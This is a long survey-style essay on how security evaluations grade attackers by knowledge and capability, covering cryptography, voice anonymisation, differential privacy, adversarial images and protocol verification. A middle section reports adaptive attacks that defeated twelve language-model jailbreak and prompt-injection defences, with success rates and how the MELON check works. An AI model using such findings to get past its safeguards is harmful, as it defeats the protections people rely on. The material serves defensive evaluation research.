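A tester who treats an open-weight model's published weights only as knowledge will give the attacker better prompts but never let it retrain the model. The result may be correct for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but it is weak evidence about one that anyone can download. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, argue that most existing evaluation practices suit server-only models and miss risks specific to open-weight ones. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 through April 2026 and found that the evaluations of most used none of the practices the paper proposes.

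### What the attacker may ask for

Cryptographers grade attackers by what they may ask for. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decrypting it takes the private key. The attacker's task concerns one encrypted message, the challenge. The standard attacks, from weakest to strongest, are:

- chosen-plaintext attack (CPA), where the attacker can obtain the encryption of any message it likes;
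- non-adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack (CCA1), where it can also have encrypted messages of its choice decrypted, but only until it receives the challenge;
- adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack (CCA2), where it can go on asking for decryptions afterwards, of anything except the challenge itself.

Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998), in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, pair each of these three attacks with two goals. An attacker breaks indistinguishability if it can choose two messages of equal length, receive the encryption of one picked at random, and identify which one it received noticeably more often than by guessing. It breaks non-malleability if, given an encrypted message, it can make a different one whose contents are related to the original's in some meaningful way, such as being one greater. A dishonest bidder might use this to beat a sealed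 bid without reading it. The three attacks and two goals give six notions of security, and Bellare and colleagues determine, for every pair, whether one implies the other.

For a fixed goal, security against a stronger attack implies security against a weaker one, as in a graded family. For a fixed attack, non-malleability implies indistinguishability. The proof turns an attacker who can tell which message was encrypted into one who breaks non-malleability. The new attacker identifies the message, flips every bit, and encrypts the result, producing a ciphertext of a related message.

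The reverse implication holds only under CCA2, where an attacker who can make a related encrypted message can ask for its decryption and so learn about the challenge. Indistinguishability under CCA2 therefore implies the other five notions.

In other cases, indistinguishability does not guarantee non-malleability. For example, a scheme that satisfies indistinguishability under CCA1 can be modified to encrypt each message twice, first as it is and then with every bit flipped. Decryption ignores the second half. The modified scheme still satisfies indistinguishability under CCA1, but anyone can swap the halves to produce a valid encryption of the flipped message. It therefore fails non-malleability even under CPA, the weakest attack. Bellare and colleagues also show that non-malleability under CPA does not imply indistinguishability under CCA1, so neither notion implies the other. A tester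 who changes the goal between levels can't assume that the attacker at the higher level is harder to stop.

The sequence from CPA to CCA2 shows how much an attacker gains from being allowed to request decryptions. It cannot show how much knowing the design helps, because the attacker knows the algorithm and the public key throughout. The last step, from CCA1 to CCA2, only lets the attacker keep requesting decryptions after seeing the challenge ciphertext.

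At the CPA level, the power to encrypt chosen messages comes from knowledge in some systems and from a capability in others. The attacker needs only the public key to encrypt any message with public-key encryption, but with private-key encryption, where one secret key both encrypts and decrypts, someone has to encrypt messages for the attacker. Bellare and colleagues report the cryptographer Oded Goldreich's remark that without this help, non-malleability no longer implies indistinguishability in the private-key case. The proof above would fail at its last step, because the attacker could not encrypt the flipped message.

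### What the attacker can spend

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a US research organisation's study of how someone might steal a leading AI model, grades attackers by their resources. Its five operational capacity categories combine funding, expertise, workforce, infrastructure and existing access to the organisation into one scale. Each category is defined to include the capacities of all those below it. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, part of a scenario about AI development, summarises the lowest as amateurs with up to $1,000, several days and no infrastructure or inside access. The second covers professional hackers with up to $10,000 and several weeks. The highest covers the best-resourced state operations.

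RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to military takeover, and rates how feasible each is for five categories of attacker, on a scale of 1 to 5. Eight of these methods are probably infeasible for the three least capable categories but feasible for the fourth or fifth. An organisation worried only about the first three categories can skip the defences specific to those eight methods. The ratings are a rough average of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers.

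This scale cannot separate knowledge from other advantages. A state agency may have more money, more staff, a bribed employee and a list of software flaws that nobody else has found. Only the list is clearly knowledge, and the agency may have bought it. If the agency succeeds where a criminal gang would fail, the scale does not show whether the gang would succeed with the same list. The ratings also reflect whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk, which depends on motive as much as means.

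*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) uses the same five categories for the theft of research ideas. The attacker is trying to steal knowledge, but that knowledge is part of its goal, so the scale still measures resources. Participants rated attacks through people and through the defender's lapses as highly feasible for all five categories. For example, a listener with no budget can learn an idea from a researcher who talks too freely at a conference.

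### Knowledge and power raised together

Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, came closer to a graded family, using attackers on differentially private training. This kind of training limits what anyone can learn about a single example in the training data. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible results, the training algorithm M must satisfy

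Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. With ε = 4, a result can be about 55 times as likely with the example as without it, ignoring δ. The usual method limits how much each example can affect a training step and then adds random noise. Theory gives an upper bound on ε. Nasr and colleagues measured a lower bound by attacking: they trained a model on D or D′ and had the attacker guess which. If FP and FN are the rates of its two kinds of error, then ε is at least

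max( ln((1 − δ − FP)/FN), ln((1 − δ − FN)/FP) ).

Most attacks were run 1,000 times and the error rates were estimated cautiously, so even an attacker who was always right could not have shown an ε above 5.60.

| Attacker | Sees | Controls | Measured lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | final model's outputs | nothing | 0.31 where theory allows 4 (CIFAR-10 images) |
| Static poisoning | final model | one crafted example | higher than API access |
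| Intermediate poisoning | every model produced during training | one crafted example | 0.25 where theory allows 2 (shopping records), slightly above static poisoning |
| Adaptive poisoning | every model produced during training | a new crafted example at each step | 0.37 where theory allows 2 (shopping records) |
| Gradient | every model produced during training | the training update itself | higher than adaptive poisoning |
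| Dataset | every model produced during training | the update and the whole dataset | 3.6 where theory allows 4 |

The figures come from different datasets and guarantees, so they don't form a single rising series. They date from 2021, and a better attack could raise any of the lower bounds. In the last row, the theoretical bound was nearly exact against an attacker with every power the theory assumes, which answered the paper's main question. A better proof therefore couldn't improve the bound much without assuming a weaker attacker.

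The sequence is much less informative about knowledge, because only the step from static to intermediate poisoning changes what the attacker sees and nothing else. That step helped the attacker only slightly. The step from API access to static poisoning lets the attacker craft an example, which involves training substitute models with the trainer's own settings and so takes both extra knowledge and extra computing. The steps after intermediate poisoning add control over the training.

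Revealing the intermediate models can still be harmful. They helped little when the attacker couldn't act on what it saw, but Nasr and colleagues found that the attacker could make good use of them once it could also change its example at each step. To measure how much the models help in that case, a tester would also need an attacker that changes its example at each step without seeing them. None of the six attackers does this, and Nasr and colleagues considered it computationally intractable to test every combination.

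## What measurements show as the attacker learns more

Researchers who disguise voices have measured something close to a clean graded family of threat models. A recording reveals who is speaking as well as what they say, so engineers build anonymisers, programs that change the voice but keep the words. The attacker has a sample of someone's ordinary speech and wants to find that person's recordings in a public collection of disguised ones. This goal can stay the same while the attacker learns more about the disguise.

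### Three attackers on a disguised voice

Srivastava, Vauquier and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Voice Conversion-Based Privacy Protection Against Informed Attackers*, objected that all earlier studies had assumed an attacker who didn't know about the disguise. They tested voice conversion, which makes one speaker sound like another, called the target. The software could use the same target for everybody, one target per user, or a new random target for each recording. They tried three attackers:

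- The ignorant attacker does not know about the conversion. It trains a speaker-recognition program on ordinary speech and compares its sample directly with the disguised recordings.
- The semi-informed attacker knows the conversion method and how the software chooses targets, but not which targets it chose. It converts its own training speech and its sample in the same way, with targets drawn at random from the same 100 voices, so the program learns to recognise people through the disguise.
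- The informed attacker also knows the actual targets and uses them when it converts its own speech.

The recognition program scores how likely it is that a recording comes from a given speaker, and the attacker claims a match if the score is above a threshold θ. A higher threshold gives fewer false matches but misses more true ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally common:

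EER = P_fa(θ) = P_miss(θ).

Here P_fa is the share of different-speaker pairs that the attacker wrongly accepts, and P_miss is the share of same-speaker pairs that it wrongly rejects. An attacker that guesses at random has an equal error rate of 50%, and one that is always right has 0%, so a low rate means a successful attack. By monotonicity, the equal error rate of the best possible attack cannot rise as the attacker learns more.

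The test collection had 1,496 recordings of 29 people reading audiobooks. With no disguise, the equal error rate was 4.31%. The table gives the rates for two of the three conversion methods, one that warps the frequencies of the voice and one that uses a neural network to separate the speaker from the words.

| Method and choice of target | Ignorant | Semi-informed | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warping, same target for everybody | 24.27% | 12.84% | 4.71% |
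| Warping, one target per user | 30.99% | 23.37% | 3.91% |
| Warping, new target per recording | 27.38% | 6.32% | 6.32% |
| Neural network, same target for everybody | 27.68% | 13.64% | 4.71% |
| Neural network, one target per user | 32.20% | 43.03% | 0.20% |
| Neural network, new target per recording | 30.59% | 5.42% | 5.52% |

The informed attacker did about as well on disguised recordings as on undisguised ones, so the conversion left enough trace of the original speaker for such an attacker to use. When the neural network gave each user one target voice, the informed attacker did even better than on undisguised speech. The disguise itself probably helped, because an attacker who knows which user has which target can identify the user from the target voice. Srivastava and colleagues consider the informed attacker unrealistic unless everybody has the same target. The software may be public,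 but a user's own target is much harder to discover.

Choosing a new target for every recording gave the least protection against the semi-informed attacker. Training on many random conversions seems to have taught the recognition program to ignore the target. The neural network's recordings with random targets were also nearly useless for training a speech recogniser, which made more errors than there were words to recognise.

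### How the semi-informed attacker became standard

The VoicePrivacy initiative, formed in 2020, runs public competitions for anonymisers. Its first competition used the ignorant attacker and a "lazy-informed" one, who disguises the sample but still uses a recognition program trained on ordinary speech. According to *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021), the ignorant attacker's average equal error rate was 3.29% without a disguise and between 22.56% and 53.37% with one. Several anonymisers raised the rate above 50%, which looks like complete protection. The lazy-informed attacker's average error rate was lower for every anonymiser.

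Some of the falls were large. Tomashenko, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Supplementary material to the paper The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge*, list one anonymiser whose equal error rate on a set of female voices fell from 42.52% against an ignorant attacker to 0.73% against a better-informed one, well below the 7.66% for the same voices undisguised. In tests against only the ignorant attacker, it would have looked like one of the better entries. The organisers concluded that designers should assume a strong attacker.

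By the 2024 competition, the standard test assumed a semi-informed attacker, who has access to the anonymiser but not to its random choices. *Listen to the Features* (2026) describes the same assumption in the 2026 protocol. *VoxAnon* (2026), which tests three anonymisers and undisguised speech against four attackers, treats this as the worst realistic case because an attacker could not realistically learn how voices were randomly assigned. Some studies still use other attackers, such as the one in *The Content Leash* (2026), who is unaware of the disguise.

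The extra knowledge also helps by other measures. In *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (2026), recognition programs trained on anonymised speech ranked the right speaker first more often than programs trained on ordinary speech. But an evaluation can easily change something else along with the attacker's knowledge. *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy* (2026) gives its ignorant and semi-informed attackers the same goal and the same recordings but different speaker-recognition models, so if the semi-informed attacker does better, part of the improvement may come from the model.

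### Better attacks with the same knowledge

The standard attacker in 2024 had plenty of knowledge but did not fully use it. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* that the organisers' attack ignored several clues, including similarities in what people say. They therefore invited teams to attack seven anonymisers, and gave each team anonymised recordings, training speech from before and after anonymisation, a description of each anonymiser and, where available, its code.

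With the supplied attack, the four best-protected anonymisers had average equal error rates of 40% to 43% on the final test recordings. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best new attacks cut the rates by a relative 25% to 44%. A 44% cut would take a rate of 40% to about 22%. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) reports that the four anonymisers dropped two privacy categories, from the one requiring an equal error rate of at least 40% to the one requiring at least 20%, and that the ranking of the anonymisers changed. It attributes some high error rates to attacks that generalised badly rather than to effective anonymisation.

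The semi-informed attacker was already the standard, so none of this improvement came from giving the attacker a higher level of knowledge. The improvement undermines a claim in *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026) that, with a few exceptions, the standard semi-informed attack gives a lower bound on privacy. A particular attack gives only an upper bound, since privacy may be worse than its result shows. Measurements can also stop being comparable when the standard attack improves. *LiveAnon* (2026) reports its 2024-protocol and 2026-protocol results separately because the 2026 attacker first trains on a large amount of converted speech.

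*Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems*, a paper by Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi presented in August 2025, describes an attack that uses only the timing of speech. They chose an anonymiser that changes pitch and energy but keeps the length of every speech sound. Their speaker-recognition model learned from the sound lengths in ordinary speech and needed no retraining on anonymised speech, although they gave it exact transcripts. With one recording on each side of the comparison, its equal error rate was 30.0%, compared with 22.9% for a semi-informed attack on the sound itself. With eight recordings on each side, the rates fell to 3.9% and 2.0% respectively.

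For these two attacks, going from one recording to eight mattered far more than retraining on the disguise. A tester who gave better-informed attackers more recordings could therefore mistake the effect of the extra recordings for the effect of greater knowledge.

### Equal error rates that hide the danger

The equal error rate gives false matches and missed matches equal weight, but an attacker may care more about one than the other. The evaluation recordings for the attacker competition make 997 same-speaker pairs and 20,653 different-speaker pairs. At an equal error rate of 5%, the attacker would find about 947 true matches but also claim about 1,033 false ones, so more than half of its claimed matches would be wrong. An attacker who wants to expose a few people with confidence would set a much higher threshold, and the equal error rate does not measure accuracy at that threshold.

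In *VoxGuard*, Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) measured the difference on one of the 2024 anonymisers. All their attackers could use the anonymiser to make their own disguised speech. Some used a ready-made speaker-recognition program, and others first adapted it to disguised speech. An attacker with many recordings of a person could compare a new recording either with the average of those recordings or with the closest one.

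The table gives results for the adapted programs on real speech with varied wording. The last column shows the share of true matches the attacker finds when allowing one false match per 10,000 different-speaker pairs.

| Recordings per speaker | Comparison | Equal error rate | True matches found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | average | 36.30% | 0.18% |
| 30 | closest | 35.09% | 18.83% |
| 200 | average | 36.53% | 0.28% |
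| 200 | closest | 20.75% | 52.82% |

With 30 recordings, the attack that averages over them and the attack that looks for the closest one have nearly the same equal error rate, but the second finds about a hundred times as many matches at the strict threshold. Averaging dilutes a very strong resemblance to one recording, while looking for the closest recording preserves it. The second attack still gives uncertain results for most people, which keeps its equal error rate high, but it identifies some with near certainty, so the disguise fails to protect them.

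Adapting the program mattered too. With 30 recordings and the closest-recording comparison, the ready-made program found only 0.08% of matches at the strict threshold. Tsaprazlis and colleagues conclude that testers should report success at low false-positive rates. They also tested attacks that sought the speaker's gender or accent instead of identity. Simple classifiers trained for this recovered both almost perfectly from disguised speech.

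### Detectors for altered images

An early AI security experiment with graded attacker knowledge tested detectors, programs that try to catch maliciously altered images before they fool a classifier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten published detection methods against three attackers. The zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the detection method and training procedure, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. The perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters and can try to fool the classifier and the detector at once.

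These threat models differ only in what the attacker knows about the defence, since even the zero-knowledge attacker can work directly on the undefended classifier. A detector that catches only the zero-knowledge attacker's images stops being useful once an attacker learns that it exists. None of the ten detectors tested in the paper, which is subtitled *Bypassing Ten Detection Methods*, was a reliable defence against an attacker who took it into account.

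### Twelve defences of language models

Eight years later, Nasr and colleagues studied twelve defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce something its designer forbids. Others were meant to stop prompt injections, in which an outsider puts instructions into material the model reads while working for someone else.

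The study covers three access settings: white-box, black-box with scores, and black-box with final output only. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Added instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
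| Training on known attacks | StruQ | every case tested |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
| Check that relies on a secret | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge |

Fixed collections of attacks had succeeded far less often in earlier tests, with rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The figures in the table come from different test sets, so they can't be used to rank the defences. They also don't show how much each access setting adds to attack success, because the researchers did not test every defence in all three settings.

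The adaptive attackers had other advantages besides extra knowledge, so only the MELON result comes close to isolating the effect of knowledge. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless hidden request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model tries to take the same actions both times. Actions that recur without the user's request probably come from an outsider's instructions. The automated search succeeded 76% of the time without being told about this check, and 95% of the time when it had the paper and the implementation details. Keeping the check secret therefore lowered the search's success rate by 19 percentage points, but the defence still failed most of the time.

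Skill sometimes mattered more than information. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants, who had limited information and feedback. On a selected set of tasks and defences, the participants collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

### The same defence under several threat models

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, June 2026) varies what the attacker can do instead of what the attacker knows. Some providers want to prevent distillation, in which someone makes a cheap copy of an expensive language model (the teacher) by training a smaller model (the student) on its answers. The paper examines a defence called antidistillation sampling, which slightly changes the teacher's choice of words so that its answers remain usable but make poor training material.

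They describe an attacker by its query budget, its data budget (how many different questions it has) and its interface (which inputs the provider accepts and which outputs it returns). The data budget was always 5,231 school mathematics problems. They tested five strengths of the defence, all of which left the teacher at least 70% accurate.

| Query budget | May start the teacher's answer | What the attacker does | Effect on the student |
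|---|---|---|---|
| one per problem | no | trains on the answers as they are | large loss of accuracy |
| one per problem | no | first deletes repetitive passages | recovers much of the loss |
| at least two per problem on average | no | also asks again after wrong answers | almost no loss at the three weakest strengths |
| up to four per problem on average | yes | the same, supplying the first word | almost no loss at any strength |

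The original evaluation used only the attacker in the top row. At one setting, that attacker's student lost about 40% of its accuracy while the teacher lost 20%, so the defence appeared to work. The attacker in the second row falls under the same threat model, because deleting repetitions requires no extra queries and no knowledge of the defence. The first result therefore overstated the protection even under the original threat model.

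The third row depends on the query budget, which the original evaluation set equal to the number of problems. Libon and colleagues see no reason for the two to match. The defence also spoils some answers for honest users, who have to ask again, so an attacker should be allowed at least as many queries as honest users need. At the stronger settings, that budget was enough for nearly complete recovery.

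The last row depends on whether the provider lets customers supply the beginning of an answer. DeepSeek does, but Anthropic removed the option from its newer Claude models. At each query budget, this option added about five percentage points to the student's accuracy. Whether antidistillation sampling works therefore depends on the provider, and a provider that later adds the option would need to test the defence again.

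### Reading the curve

Results for each level of a graded family can be plotted as a curve of protection against attacker knowledge. A sudden fall at one level suggests that the defence relied on keeping that level's new information secret. With a new target for each recording, the frequency-warping anonymiser's equal error rate fell from 27.38% to 6.32% when the attacker learned the method, and learning the targets made no further difference. Hiding the targets would therefore not protect users, and their privacy would last only until someone worked out which anonymiser they used. For the neural network with one target per user, protection fell sharply when the attacker learned the targets. Its designer could publish the code but would have to keep secret which voice each user was assigned.

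A steady decline means that several pieces of information each help the attacker, so keeping any one of them secret would not restore the protection. When everybody shared a target, the warping method's rate fell from 24.27% to 12.84% to 4.71%.

A flat curve is harder to interpret. The defence may be strong and not depend on secrecy, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. It may be so weak that even the least informed attacker succeeds, as with the spam filter that gives every aware spammer nine tests. Or the tester's attack may not use the new information. The height of the curve distinguishes a strong defence from a weak one, but an attack that doesn't use the new information can produce the same curve as a strong defence.

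The shape of the decline also depends on how the tester divided the attacker's knowledge into levels. Two small leaks produce a steady decline if the tester adds them one at a time, but a sudden fall if the tester adds them together. The order in which they are added can also change which one looks important, as with the spammer's two collections of mail.

The choice of attack also affects how the rates fall as the attacker learns more. Srivastava and colleagues ran their experiment with two kinds of voice summary, x-vectors (used in the table of results above) and i-vectors. For warping with a new target per recording, the three rates were 27.38%, 6.32% and 6.32% with x-vectors, and 49.15%, 18.76% and 9.84% with i-vectors. The anonymiser and the attackers' knowledge were the same, but the x-vector rate fell only at the first step, while the i-vector rate fell at both. A tester with only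 i-vectors would have concluded that hiding the targets still gave some protection, but it gave none against the better x-vector attack.

### When a better-informed attacker does worse

One row of the voice results seems to violate monotonicity. When the neural network gave each user one target, the semi-informed attacker did considerably worse than the ignorant attacker, with an equal error rate of 43.03% compared with 32.20%.

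The success rate of the best possible attack, V(K), never falls as the attacker learns more, but an experiment measures only the attack that the tester built. If the tester's attack at a higher knowledge level is further from the best possible one, the measured success rate can drop even though V(K) has not fallen.

It is fairly clear why the semi-informed attacker did worse than the ignorant one. It converted its sample of a person's speech to a randomly chosen target voice, which was usually not that person's own target, so it compared two different disguises of the same voice. The ignorant attacker compared the disguised recording with the person's real voice. The semi-informed attacker knew enough to do the same, and it had good reason to expect the mismatch because it knew that each user had a single target. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best attacker of a given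 type is hard.

When each recording had a new target, the informed attacker did worse against the neural network than the semi-informed one despite knowing more, by 0.10 percentage points with x-vectors and 0.50 with i-vectors. These small reversals may be due to chance, since a few recordings could account for either in a test of this size.

The remedy is to run every lower-level attack at each higher level as well, and to report the most successful. If mᵢ is the measured success of the attack built for level i, the tester reports

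rᵢ = max(m₀, m₁, …, mᵢ).

For equal error rates, the tester takes the lowest figure instead, because a lower rate means a more successful attack. In their competition plan, Tomashenko and colleagues similarly define privacy as the lowest error rate among all attackers. The next table applies the rule to the puzzling row, using both kinds of voice summary.

| | Ignorant | Semi-informed | Informed |
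|---|---|---|---|
| x-vectors | 32.20% | 43.03% | 0.20% |
| i-vectors | 47.74% | 43.93% | 0.20% |
| Reported | 32.20% | 32.20% | 0.20% |

The corrected figure for the semi-informed attacker is nearly 11 percentage points lower than the original. One target per user is still the safest of the three choices against that attacker, as Srivastava and colleagues concluded, but by a smaller margin. The uncorrected row suggests that publishing the method would make users safer, but the corrected row shows only that nobody in this experiment found a way to benefit from knowing it.

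If the system, the test inputs and the attacker's capability are the same at every level, the tester can reuse a lower-level result at a higher level without running the attack again. This doesn't work if the higher-level attacker has fewer queries or a smaller set of permitted changes, since it might not be able to carry out the lower-level attack. The tester should say which figures came from a lower level. Otherwise, readers may take unchanged results as evidence that the added knowledge is useless, when they may only mean that the tester's new attack was poor.

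Taking the maximum over several attacks introduces a small upward bias. If ten attacks are equally good, the highest measured success rate among them is probably above their true rate. Testers can avoid this by choosing the attack on one set of inputs and measuring it on another, and the VoicePrivacy competitions already provide separate development and evaluation recordings.

Scoring each input by the attack that works best on it suits a spammer, who can send another version of a blocked message. Someone trying to identify a voice usually never finds out whether a match was right, so they have to choose a method in advance. Scoring each recording by whichever method happened to work on it would overstate the danger from this attacker.

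### Success rates gathered from separate papers

Instead of running a graded family, a researcher might collect published success rates and sort them by what each attacker knew. Fenaux and Kerschbaum did this for recent attacks on image classifiers, using the figures in the original papers. Their results for undefended classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, include these:

| What the attacker knows | Attack | Success rate | Limit on the changes |
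|---|---|---|---|
| labels only, by querying | MASSA | 99.49% | Euclidean size |
| scores, by querying | Pixle | 98.5% | number of pixels |
| parameters | LGV | 97.1% | largest change to any pixel |
| possible architectures, training data and training procedure | BIA | 93.48% | largest change to any pixel, at most 10/256 |

In the first three rows, attackers who know more succeed less often. This is possible because the attacks had different limits, and the papers did not all attack the same classifiers. A limit on the number of altered pixels allows a different set of images than a limit on the change to each pixel, so these attackers differ in capability as well as knowledge. With the same classifier and the same limit, the best attack using the parameters must do at least as well as the best attack using labels, because an attacker with the parameters can compute the scores, and the scores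 determine the labels.

BIA, in the last row, is a transfer attack, which the attacker develops on substitute models and then uses on the real one. Fenaux and Kerschbaum take its high success rate as a sign that such attacks may be easier than people had thought. The figure shows that one transfer attack worked well on the classifiers it faced, but the six-point gap between 93.48% and 99.49% does not measure the value of being able to query the real model. Two other transfer attacks that used the same kinds of information as BIA succeeded only 79.65% and 72.4% of the time. One could completely alter up to 1,024 pixels, and the paper on the other did not state a limit on its changes. Fenaux and Kerschbaum suspect that the spread comes partly from better methods and partly from the different limits.

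Papers may not count success in the same way either. The classifiers that BIA attacked already got about a quarter of unaltered images wrong, so an attack that did nothing could have a success rate of about 25% if every wrong answer counted. The compilation also includes a transfer attack with a 19.14% success rate against the VGG-16 classifier design, but another paper's VGG-16 model got 29.86% of images wrong with no attack. Unless the two models were very different, the paper reporting the 19.14% rate probably counted only images that the classifier had originally got right.

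Fenaux and Kerschbaum found one closely matched pair of attacks, from two papers. Both targeted what was almost certainly the same defended classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and both attackers had its parameters and similar data. One attack succeeded 21.32% of the time and the other 46.99%. The more successful attacker also knew the loss function used in training, but Fenaux and Kerschbaum doubt that this explains a gap this large. They think it more likely that the weaker attack made poor use of the available information.

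## Testing every combination of compromised assets

Attackers in published work often differ in several ways at once. One may have a model's parameters, while another has stolen the training data and can also send queries. A tester can cover these differences by testing every combination of assets an attacker might obtain or control, which is called full enumeration. The tester fixes the goal, lists n assets, and tests all 2ⁿ subsets, treating each as the set the attacker has compromised. The list can include both a stolen dataset and a stolen signing key, so the cases may differ in capability as well as knowledge. Each extra asset doubles the number of cases, so three assets give 8, ten give 1,024, and twenty give more than a million.

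Researchers have taken this approach furthest with security protocols, the fixed exchanges of messages that computers use to prove who they are and agree on keys. A protocol is small enough to describe exactly, and a program called a verifier can search for attacks on it. The analyst can repeat the search with different assets compromised. Verifiers usually assume the Dolev–Yao attacker, who controls the network but has no secret keys.

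### Eight cases for a small protocol

*Trust a Few* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) gives an example with only two messages. B wants to be sure A is answering right now. B sends A a random number, the challenge. A signs the challenge together with both names and sends back the signature, which B checks with A's public key.

The three assets are A's signing key, B's signing key, and B's source of random numbers. The source counts as compromised if B reuses a challenge. The table covers all eight combinations.

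| Signing keys the attacker has | New challenge | Repeated challenge |
|---|---|---|
| neither | safe | replay |
| B's | safe | replay |
| A's | forgery | forgery or replay |
| both | forgery | forgery or replay |

In a forgery, the attacker signs the challenge with A's key. In a replay, the attacker records A's signature in one session and resends it when the same challenge comes up again. The protocol is safe in two of the eight cases. B's key doesn't affect this goal, although B might need it for another one.

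Mittal and Thakkar also consider a variant in which A, instead of signing the reply, encrypts it twice, under two keys that A and B share. A forger needs both keys. The variant is safe in three of its eight cases: when the attacker has compromised nothing, only the first key, or only the second.

### Compromise rules and rankings of protocols

Basin and Cremers (2009), in *From Dolev-Yao to Strong Adaptive Corruption*, started with the Dolev–Yao attacker and added separate rules for what else it could learn. The rules cover long-term keys, which identify a party across many conversations; session keys, which protect a single conversation; and the internal state a party holds while the protocol is running. Each combination of rules is a different adversary model.

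It also matters whose key the attacker steals and when. Someone who steals A's long-term key can pose as A, but a good protocol can prevent key compromise impersonation, in which the thief uses A's key to pose as somebody else when talking to A. A protocol has weak perfect forward secrecy if a conversation the attacker did not interfere with stays secret even when long-term keys leak later. An analyst can combine rules to test for these properties separately or together.

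Basin and Cremers built their rules into an existing verifier, Scyther. In *Know Your Enemy* (2014), they used it to rank protocols by the adversaries they withstand. One protocol ranks at least as high as another if it withstands every adversary model that the other does. If protocol P survives both the later theft of long-term keys and the theft of other sessions' keys, while Q survives only the first, P ranks above Q. A protocol that survives only leaks of internal state cannot be ranked against either. Basin and Cremers corrected some previously published rankings this way and also found new attacks.

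Even a single adversary model can take a lot of work. *Formal Analysis of EDHOC Key Establishment for Constrained IoT Devices* (Norrman, Sundararajan and Bruni, 2020) studies a protocol that lets small devices such as sensors agree on keys. Interpreting the specification and building a model of it took several months, and the Tamarin verifier needed a handwritten guide to finish. The modeled attacker could steal long-term private keys and, separately, the temporary private keys made for one session. The model separates the two because a device may keep its long-term keys in a secure module and its temporary keys somewhere less protected.

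All four of EDHOC's authentication methods had perfect forward secrecy. An attacker could learn the session key only by stealing a party's long-term key before that party finished the run, or a temporary key after the run had started. A list of assets for this property therefore needs two entries for each long-term key: theft before the end of the run and theft afterwards. These entries give three cases instead of four, because an attacker who has the key before the end still has it afterwards.

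The methods did less well on authentication. Some did not guarantee that each completed run by one party matched a separate run by the other with the same session key. A device could also share a key with a trusted but compromised partner instead of the intended one.

In *An Extensive Formal Analysis of Multi-factor Authentication Protocols*, Jacomme and Kremer (2018) tested every combination of a set of threats to logins that use a password and a second device. The threats included phishing, several kinds of malware on the user's computer or phone, and users who skip a check they are supposed to make. A program generated the combinations and ran the ProVerif verifier on each one for versions of Google's two-step login and the U2F security-key standard. In *A Comprehensive, Formal and Automated Analysis of the EDHOC Protocol* (2023), Jacomme, Klein and colleagues studied EDHOC under many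 combinations of compromise and also allowed for weaknesses in the cryptography itself. They confirmed that EDHOC was secure under the most basic threat models but found several weaknesses under more advanced ones, and the working group adopted their fixes.

In *Automated Security Analysis of Exposure Notification Systems*, Morio, Esiyok and colleagues (2022) studied phone apps that warned people who had been near someone with COVID-19. They set out to find the exact conditions under which an attacker could cause a false alert, if any part of the system could be compromised, including phones, health authorities and national servers. They found 27 attack patterns across three systems, a list that is much easier to use than a table of every possible combination. They concluded that the centralised French design was more vulnerable to attackers who wanted to send false alerts to large numbers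 of people.

### Minimal attack sets and largest safe sets

Results are monotonic, meaning that if compromising one set of assets breaks the defense, compromising those assets and others also breaks it. The tester therefore needs to list only the minimal breaking sets, those that would no longer break the defense if any one asset were removed, because they determine the result for every other set.

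A minimal attack set is a set of compromised assets that is enough for the attack and from which nothing can be removed. A largest safe set is one that does not allow an attack but would if the attacker gained any other asset on the list. If M₁, …, Mₖ are the minimal attack sets and S₁, …, Sₘ the largest safe sets, then for any set C of compromised assets:

- C is broken exactly when Mᵢ ⊆ C for some i;
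- C is safe exactly when C ⊆ Sⱼ for some j.

The signed protocol has two minimal attack sets, {A's signing key} and {B's random numbers}, and one largest safe set, {B's signing key}. In the variant with double encryption, the minimal attack sets are {first key, second key} and {B's random numbers}, and the largest safe sets are {first key} and {second key}.

Each list can be worked out from the other. A set of compromised assets is safe if it leaves out at least one member of every minimal attack set, so the largest safe sets leave out no more than necessary. In the double-encryption variant, a safe set must leave out the random numbers and at least one of the two keys, so there are two largest safe sets, one for each key left out.

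### The least a protocol must trust

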